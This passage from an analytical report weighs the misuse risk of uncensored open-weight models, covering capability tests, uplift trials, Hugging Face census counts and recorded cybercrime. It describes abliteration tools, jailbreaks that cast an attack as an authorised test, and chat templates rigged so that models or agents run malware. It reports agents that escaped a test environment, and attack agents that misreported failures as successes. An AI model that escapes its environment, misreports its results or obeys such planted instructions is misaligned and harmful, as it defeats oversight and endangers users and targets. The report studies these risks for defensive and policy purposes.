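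Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which it had been told not to do. High scores on published flaws may therefore overstate how well a model would do against unfamiliar software.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed models acquire a dangerous ability first, the lag before open models catch up is the time defenders have to prepare. After that, anyone can have the ability without safeguards. Estimates of the lag differ because testers use different tasks and compare different models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed models that performed about equally well and counts the months between their releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using an index of cyber ability from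 the research group Epoch AI. CAISI (2026) compared general ability when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later gave a figure for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
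| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls on the network lacks hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

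The lag appears to have shrunk. AISI had measured it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its newer figures may slightly understate what open models can do, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. But it does not claim the trend will continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had not matched them.

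Open models are also cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker who expects most attempts to fail. AISI estimates that one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run.

In one recent test, five closed models did no better than two open ones. In November 2026 the Israeli security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications built for the test and gave all seven models the same 100 leads to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, the other open model, averaged 86 per cent and was the only model to find every flaw at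 least once across three runs.

Because A Security built the applications for the test, no model could have seen the flaws in training. But the test included closed models only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic. It also placed each model inside A Security's system of four cooperating agents, which may have helped weaker models more than strong ones. The test measured how well models find planted flaws in web applications, which is a narrower skill than taking over a network.

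The warnings of 2023 did not establish whether later open models would have dangerous abilities. Open models now have such abilities in cyberattacks, at least against weak targets. By autumn 2026, anyone with enough hardware could run a model without refusals that came close, on some tests, to a system that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release that spring. These results are weak evidence about biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and OpenAI's worst-case test in biology, the best public one, covers a model from August 2025.

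### Trials with people

An automated test leaves out the person who has to ask the right questions, spot the wrong answers and do the physical work. A trial with human participants can show how much difference the model makes to that person, but only if it includes a comparison group using ordinary sources such as the internet. If the trial is about uncensored models, the model must also answer freely, because otherwise a poor result may only show that the refusals worked.

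Gopal and colleagues (2023) met the second condition but not the first in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Participants played would-be attackers and asked two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 openly malicious questions about how to obtain a pandemic virus. One version had its safeguards, and the other had been fine-tuned to remove them. The original usually refused, while the uncensored version gave some participants nearly all the key information they would have needed.

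Critics objected that the experiment had no group that used only the internet. It compared a model that refuses with one that does not, so it measured how removing refusals changed the answers people got. It could not show that participants learned more than they could have from a search engine and the scientific literature. It also did not test whether anyone could turn the information into a virus. Gopal and colleagues' main conclusion concerned future models, which they expected to be more capable.

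In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the research institute RAND, compared biological attack plans made with and without a chatbot. Small teams planned an attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using one of two chatbots. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

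The RAND team did not remove the chatbots' refusals, so its participants had to find ways around them. The lack of a difference could mean that the models of 2023 lacked the information needed to help, that the refusals blocked useful answers, or that the benefit was too small to detect with only about a dozen teams. The study is reassuring about what ordinary chatbots offered at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about an uncensored model.

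*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published by OpenAI in January 2024, reports a trial that met both conditions for some of its participants. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

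Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports a much larger effect. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. The groups were small and the margins of error wide. Participants were also scored on a written plan, which a language model is well suited to improve. Even so, the result suggests that by 2025 a capable model that never refused could help people considerably with the planning stage.

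Making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as planning. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help novices with this work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading chatbots for laboratory tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. Of those with chatbots, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

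The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the chatbots. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

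Hong and colleagues used leading commercial chatbots in their trial, not an uncensored open-weight model. If safeguards blocked some of the novices' questions, an uncensored model of equal ability might have helped more. It seems more likely that the chatbots answered every question, because most questions in such a trial would concern ordinary laboratory technique, which chatbots have little reason to refuse. In that case, the trial isolates the steps after getting an answer, and it indicates that good answers alone did not get many novices through the work.

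The Claude Opus 4 trial and the laboratory trial both used closed models from mid-2025, but their results are now relevant to open models too. CAISI estimates that the best open models of spring 2026 had roughly the general ability of closed models from late summer 2025. If biological ability follows general ability, an uncensored model today could probably help about as much as the models in those two trials did. Those models helped participants a good deal with a written plan, but their help with laboratory work was uncertain and perhaps small.

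### What a null result can exclude

Too few people succeeded in the laboratory trial for it to prove that chatbots give novices no help. Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. With so few successes, two or three more in either group would change the comparison, and a trial can detect only a very large effect.

By a standard calculation, if 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without help, the chatbots would have to raise the rate to about 22 per cent, more than triple, for a trial of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The results are compatible with anything from a substantial fall in the completion rate to a doubling of it. To detect a doubling reliably, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

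The trial rules out the most alarming possibility, that chatbots from mid-2025 could take most novices through the whole process, because only four of the 77 finished. The results suggest that the true completion rate for similar people with the same tools was below about 13 per cent. That is strong evidence against the idea that untrained people lacked only a helpful model, and it fits the view that hands-on skill is a bottleneck.

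The trial with novices is weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, which depends on the most able people who might attempt an attack, not on the average novice. The participants had a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention, but a real attacker could have more time, prior training or skilled accomplices. A model that does little for beginners might still help a trained biologist past one difficult step, which a trial with novices cannot measure.

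None of these trials used a model released in 2026. In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent is a set of sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 and its smaller version. According to Kumari, the larger model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller model turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

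These sessions show that a person can produce a serious attack tool with an open model at very little cost. They do not measure uplift, because the users were security researchers who knew what to ask for and could recognise a working result, and nobody attempted the same tasks without the model. A trial with novices would be easier to run here than in biology, since it needs no laboratory and participants could attack a simulated network. It would also be more informative about uncensored models, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a novice in a laboratory still has to do the equivalent work by hand.

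## Counts of uncensored models and their distribution

The available counts rule out lack of access to uncensored models as a reason for the small recorded harm. In September 2026, the company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census of Hugging Face. It found 3,471 original uncensored models dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so that a model takes up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer.

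### How 10a Labs counted

The team searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages where people publish models and datasets). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges of several models, malicious datasets and false matches. It rejected 30 per cent as false matches, which left 12,360 repositories.

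GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown. But only a very high error rate would suggest a shortage of uncensored models, because more than 1,700 originals would remain even if half were misclassified.

At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The busiest of the three takes requests from the public and has partly automated its copying.

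Output rose sharply after the release of Heretic, the program that automates abliteration. Accounts published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months that followed. Heretic probably explains only part of the rise. 10a Labs attributes 54 per cent of the originals from early 2026 to it, which leaves roughly 150 a month, still well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, since a fifth of all originals in the census carry no sign of the method used.

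Most of these models are not among the most capable. About 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards. In FAR.AI's tests, models of that size had much less knowledge of dangerous subjects than the largest ones did. The census is therefore better evidence of how easily people can find a model that will answer harmful requests than of how easily they can find one with expert knowledge. But an attacker needs only one good model, and uncensored versions of some of the strongest open models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5.3, are public.

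### Why other totals differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories of uncensored models by searching for keywords and then excluding other kinds of AI system, such as image generators. Some of the keywords, including "roleplay" and "unlock", also match fiction-writing models that may still refuse harmful requests. The total includes both original models and copies.

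Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models by tracing the models and datasets from which others were made. Many repositories have little description of their contents, but often list these sources. Lin and colleagues used these links to build a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. They trained a classifier on models and datasets whose status was clear from their descriptions, then used it to label the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the network. For example, if a model's maker had fine-tuned it on a dataset of harmful answers, the classifier could label it uncensored even if the maker never used the word.

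The classifier was right 98.9 per cent of the time on models with known labels, compared with 74 per cent for a keyword search. It is probably less accurate on other models, because those with known labels had unusually clear descriptions.

Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition, calling a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, even if it never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that had no refusals to remove. Their total is therefore higher than the number of models whose refusals somebody deliberately removed.

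In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. WXXI News put the number of abliterated models alone at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Count | Date of data | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
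| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword matches, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain tags | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

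The jump from 6,500 in July to 29,000 in September cannot be growth. The 10a Labs census found about 1,000 new repositories a month at the peak in early 2026, so two months would add a few thousand at most. CBS News must have used a wider search, so the two totals do not show a trend. The monthly counts in the 10a Labs census are better evidence of growth because the census used one method throughout.

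Many of the models in these counts are only partly uncensored, and a model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some prompts. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0 per cent on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for five unmodified ones. (10a Labs quotes a figure of 74.1 per cent from an earlier draft of the same study.) Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had identified, which answered 69 per cent of harmful prompts. Both rates are well below the 96 to 100 per cent that Alice obtained with Heretic, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

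### What people build with them

Users run these models privately, so the best public evidence of their uses is the software people write for them. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 per cent. Another 92 applications were for erotic role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

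The census classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of legal pornography. The other 75 per cent were classed as ambiguous. There was apparently no category for harmless applications, such as a program for summarising documents, so the figures cannot show what share of the applications is harmless. As with the models, nobody checked the classifications by hand.

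New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Demand seems to depend more on how easily people can run a model than on how many models exist. A few well-packaged models supply a large share of the applications.

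*Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, gives another partial view. It reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable computers that run open models with Ollama. They found hundreds of installations in which someone had explicitly removed the model's safeguards. They could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, in about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of these prompts could enable harmful activity.

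That percentage covers open models in general, and a prompt that could enable harm does not prove that anyone was harmed. The survey also missed every computer not exposed to the internet, probably including those of careful criminals, but also those of most hobbyists.

### Downloads, stars and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories. One popular unmodified model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million at the same time, so interest in uncensored models, as measured by downloads, was modest for the site.

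The total of 43.1 million downloads does not show how many people downloaded the models, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. Somebody who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time a new server starts, and a developer who tries five compressed versions adds five to the total. The total also leaves some people out, because Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories and cannot count people who get a copy from another site or from a friend.

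People can also inflate download and like counts. The Hacker News (2026) describes a malicious repository on Hugging Face that reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. Investigators suspected that its makers had faked much of this to make the page look trustworthy. Some people promote tools and models by their download totals, but outsiders cannot tell from these totals how many people downloaded them.

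GitHub stars are even weaker evidence, because a star only bookmarks a project. Most applications in the 10a Labs census attracted almost no attention. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each, and one group of 109 applications had more than a third of the total.

Counts of actual users are rare. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Even a reliable count of users would not show how many intended harm or how many people were harmed. The counts establish that an attacker can easily obtain an uncensored model, but finding out how often attackers do so requires case reports.

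### Paid access and the arguments for it

Someone who cannot run an uncensored model at home can pay a company to run it. These services used to be unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers.

10a Labs describes a company that sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company commissioned its own uncensored model from an independent developer, and reports that the model refuses 2.2 per cent of requests. Volunteers then published 73 compressed copies on Hugging Face as free downloads, which the company could not withdraw.

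In September 2026 Abliteration.ai began selling access to uncensored versions of large open models, including GLM-5.3. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers can use them through a web browser or connect them to their own software. The company presents the service as a tool for security professionals, who often need to imitate an attacker to test whether a system is safe. One of its founders said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible".

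Abliteration.ai had no robust identity checks at launch, and customers decide whether to add moderation. The service spares them the expensive hardware needed to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. But because the company runs the model, it can keep records and ban customers, as closed providers do, which might deter a cautious attacker but not an impulsive one.

At least one concrete case supports the defensive argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk about the investigation by Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder. His team tried several closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved attack methods. The team then switched to an open model, which it could adapt and run on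 its own machines.

This shows that refusals can obstruct defenders at a bad moment. It is weaker support for selling fully uncensored models to the public, because ETN does not report that the team removed every refusal, and a closed provider could solve the same problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted model. SC Media notes that some security firms value uncensored models for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

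In an NPR report carried by WXXI News, Weidmann, the creator of Heretic, said that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", meaning the large AI companies, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals will use along with everyone else. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

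Weidmann's objection is strongest where companies refuse lawful requests or where a government shapes what a model may discuss. It is much weaker for instructions on making a biological weapon, which few people want any company to supply. Removing all refusals at once treats these cases alike. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Weidmann also says that most demand for abliterated models comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but no one can check it because the use he defends is private.

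Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction, wants researchers to study ways of customising models without removing nearly all of their restrictions, according to 何. Cracken AI attempted this with an edit of Kimi K2 that targeted refusals about hacking and left many others in place.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans models whose purpose is to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malware. 何 reports that in early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same developer stayed up under labels such as "unrestricted", including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A version of GLM-5.3 from another account also stayed up, although the account claimed in the model's description that it had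 been successfully tested in writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes.

Hugging Face appears to have removed the model because of its advertised purpose, since it left models with similar abilities online. A rule based on advertised purpose is easy to apply, but a developer can easily evade it by uploading the same weights with a different description. A rule based on ability would be harder to evade, but the site would have to test thousands of models, and the rule would also remove tools that security researchers use. Stokel-Walker argues that the question of which models to remove has become more pressing since the chip company Nvidia bought the site.

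Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face did not look for uncensored models itself and intervened only when users reported them. Of the models they identified, the site had marked about 17 per cent as unsuitable for some audiences, a label that warns visitors but leaves the files in place.

Removing a repository does little once others have copied it. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had also spread to at least one of five other platforms. In the 10a Labs census, each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other people's accounts. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Hugging Face might therefore succeed in removing an obscure model, but copies of popular ones would remain.

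The few accounts that do most of the copying are a more promising target. One of the three largest has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies, since 10a Labs collected its data. If the site removed the other two, new uncensored models would probably reach ordinary computers more slowly for a while. But compressing a model is routine work, so other people could take over. Weidmann is already preparing to keep Heretic available if platforms start removing abliterated models.

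### Malware aimed at the downloaders

Attackers target some people who download uncensored models. In November 2026 the security research group Malspark examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that two offered uncensored models and the other three offered models for programming.

The attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the uncensored models' files, after the weights. Software that runs a model does not read that part of the file, so the model worked normally. The attackers then changed the chat template, a short piece of text that formats each conversation for the model. The new template made the model begin every answer with a command that looked like a technical fix. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the hidden program. *Скачанные нейросети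 сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, capture images from the webcam and get into cryptocurrency wallets.

The three programming models had templates designed to make AI agents, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, download and run a script from the internet. Malspark could not establish what the script did. The models contained no hidden program.

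Hugging Face removed all five repositories on 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. The number of victims is unknown but probably much smaller, because chatting with one of the uncensored models infected only users who also ran the command. 黃 adds that the attackers first published clean templates to attract users and made them malicious only on 26 November. The repositories had already reached 2,428 downloads by the next day, so many people may have downloaded them while they were still harmless.

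Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells protection for AI systems, had described this method sixteen months earlier. It warned that attackers could hide instructions in chat templates, and that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. It reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025. Pillar Security says the platforms it contacted did not consider this a flaw in their own systems and left users to check the models they downloaded.

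## Recorded use of uncensored models in cybercrime

The clearest case of a criminal using uncensored models against other people is BOSSAI, a hacking operation in Taiwan that came to light in November 2026. Reports of hacking with AI are common, but most involve other models. Some attackers use ordinary open-weight models with whatever safeguards the developers gave them. Others use closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually after jailbreaking them or lying about their purpose. Those cases are evidence that AI is useful to criminals, but they are little evidence of the effect of removing refusals, because the attackers hadn't removed them from the models.

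Press reports often blur these differences. In July 2026 hackers attacked Taiwan's government with AI agents. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes the tools as eight open-source AI models. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the hackers ran up to eight agents at once using two open-source agent programs, and researchers could not determine which model powered the agents. Such programs can run on closed or open models. In the BOSSAI case, Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes the models used in the attacks only as "open-weight", although the hacker chose them because they did not refuse requests.

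### The BOSSAI operation

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a hacker who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The researchers found his server, and The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that it held more than 90,000 files, including his commands, the agents' conversations and victims' data. Investigators usually have to infer an attacker's tools from the damage, but these files let them read what he had asked the models to do and how they had answered.

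Commercial models helped him build his infrastructure but resisted every time he asked them to find or exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. Several asked him to prove that the work was legal and refused when he offered no proof. Chinese open-weight models also refused and warned him about the law on hacking. He therefore turned to abliterated models that he ran himself, and used them for almost all of the attacking.

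The abliterated models did the work badly. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that some agents listed flaws that did not exist, counted failed attacks as successes and wrote inaccurate reports. The agents could not exchange messages, so the hacker copied results between them by hand. He had told them not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their task.

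Abliteration itself is probably not the main reason for these failures. In the experiments on removing refusals, edited models scored almost as well as the originals on standard tests. Acronis describes the local models as short of computing power, and a model that one person can afford to run is usually much weaker than the best commercial ones. Because the strong models refused to help, this hacker had to use weak ones. The next hacker may already be less limited, since he could rent an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 from Abliteration.ai.

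The agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, adds that they attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight other countries they had only scanned or listed targets, so the figure of eleven countries includes everywhere the hacker looked for targets, and he did damage in far fewer.

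His most serious confirmed theft was of emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, with the time, type and street-level location of each incident. The agents also took account data from a Taiwanese lender and data from three Thai universities, after picking out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions. In Mexico they compiled about 206,800 home telephone records with names and addresses. Reyes reports that they built this list from government statistics, postcode lists and data from the telecoms authority, so some of it may never have been secret.

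It is less clear whether the hacker stole medical records. Acronis writes in its summary that he took medical data. But as The Hacker News points out, in its detailed account of a Taipei fire department platform, Acronis reports only that anyone could have viewed patient data without logging in. The data was from 2018 and included heart readings and ambulance video.

Reyes found no new techniques in the successful attacks, which relied on ordinary lapses such as an unchanged default password. A competent hacker could have exploited the same lapses without AI. The agents probably helped most by letting one person try so many targets, although conventional scanning software already does some of that.

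### Confirmation from Taiwanese investigators

Acronis sells security products, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Taiwanese investigators have since confirmed part of its account. 聯合新聞網's *駭客AI入侵消防系統竊OHCA資訊 賣殯葬業者搶生意2人羈押獲准* reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau has identified three suspects, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li, and, like Acronis, calls their attack system BOSSAI. The bureau alleges that from April 2026 they broke into national and local emergency dispatch systems and sold details of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could then reach bereaved families before their competitors did.

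Investigators searched eight addresses on 12 and 13 November, and a court ordered Chang and Lin held in custody. Taoyuan's fire department, one of the targets, says it has changed its security arrangements since receiving a warning, as 張 reports in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* (2026).

The funeral trade did not depend on AI for this kind of information. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, traces the case to a quarrel in September between a bereaved family and an unregistered funeral operator surnamed Su. Su had also bought a radio tuned to the fire department's channels, which let him listen to ambulance calls. In a similar crime in September 2025, seven months before the attacks that the bureau attributes to BOSSAI, hackers working with funeral businesses broke into Kaohsiung's emergency call system. Taiwan's public broadcaster, which published 詹's report, covered that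 break-in the same month.

None of these reports identifies the models, so only Acronis provides evidence that abliterated models carried out the attacks. The arrests also cast some doubt on Acronis's high-confidence conclusion that one person in the city of Hualien was behind the operation. According to 聯合新聞網's *駭客入侵消防系統竊救護資訊 轉售殯葬業搶生意牟利*, Chang and Lin were partners and Li belonged to a different hacking group. Acronis may have found a server that only one of them used. Radar Digital cautions that nobody has tied the three suspects to every attack in the Acronis account, and no court has convicted them.

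If Acronis is right about the models, refusals made a difference to a real criminal. This hacker could build a complicated system, yet he lost the help of the best models. That would count against the claim by Narayanan and colleagues that alignment is pointless against adversaries who can write code. Even the open-weight models refused him until he switched to altered versions. But those versions were easy to get, and he used them to break into emergency services and universities. Without them he might have got the commercial models to comply, worked by hand or given up.

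Acronis says it is unclear how the commercial models would have responded to a forged letter authorising the work. Other attackers have succeeded with similar lies, so the models may have refused partly because this attacker did not try very hard to persuade them.

### Attackers who used ordinary open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that a Chinese hacker had used DeepSeek to run an agent. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers*, the agent misconfigured a file server, which exposed the whole operation to the researchers. Neither this article nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* mentions any attempt to remove the model's refusals.

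The hacker sent instructions by text message, and the agent then chose targets and attacked them without further help. In one session it found 84 servers running a particular product, identified only one as possibly vulnerable, and failed to get in. It then targeted a more widely used product and failed again. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems himself and extracted data from three of them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he did not gain full control of any target.

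Unit 42 nevertheless called the system "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That overstates the result, because the agent completed every step except breaking in. Its main achievement was fast target selection. Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of this work in minutes, which could matter a good deal once a stronger model does the attacking. The recorded session dates from May 2026, before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

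Hackers linked to the Chinese government also favour DeepSeek, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from such hackers. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

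TeamT5 says these groups choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap to run and easy to customise, and has "very low cyber guardrails". TeamT5 has recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger model, and believes hackers find it too expensive. This fits the British AI Security Institute's finding that simulated attacks cost far less with DeepSeek than with GLM-5.2. If attackers choose models by price, tests of the best open models overstate the capability of the models most attackers are using now.

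The claim about weak guardrails seems to conflict with BOSSAI, where Chinese open-weight models refused to help. The hackers may have tried different models or worded their requests differently. But if DeepSeek usually does what professional hackers ask, they have little reason to look for an uncensored version. That would help explain why uncensored models appear so rarely in reports about such groups.

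TeamT5 also claims that state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. This is weak evidence because The Straits Times doesn't report the number of attacks, the starting date or what counts as an attack. If network scans count, attacks could have doubled without the number of break-ins doubling.

Even if the number of attacks has doubled, AI may not be the cause. The groups may have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 may have become better at detecting them. A convincing test would compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not, over the same months. TeamT5 also says it cannot always identify which model a group used, so nobody can tell how much of any increase came from open-weight rather than closed models.

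### Closed models and unidentified ones

Some of the most ambitious recorded attacks used closed models. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed hackers tricked its programming agent, Claude Code, into helping them attack 30 organisations in September 2025 with little human involvement. TeamT5 describes a group that broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move through its systems, posing as an engineer doing security work. In another case, a small company that sold hacking tools to at least four groups used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

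Some attackers combine open and closed models. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, refers to an earlier campaign in which one person used Claude Code and DeepSeek to break into systems in four countries. Investigators would need detailed logs to work out how much each model contributed to the damage in such a case.

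Closed models' refusals seem to stop few of these people. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined files that attackers had left behind and found that most of the attackers could persuade models to comply without sophisticated methods. The results depended heavily on the attackers' existing skill, with novices producing malicious tools of limited use and experts producing complex ones. Someone who can persuade a strong closed model to help gains little from a weaker uncensored one except privacy and freedom from bans.

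In other cases nobody has identified the model. In the July attack on Taiwan's government, which lasted about four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream discovered the attack, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the hackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. They would not have needed that pretence with an uncensored model, so they were probably using an ordinary open-weight model or a closed one.

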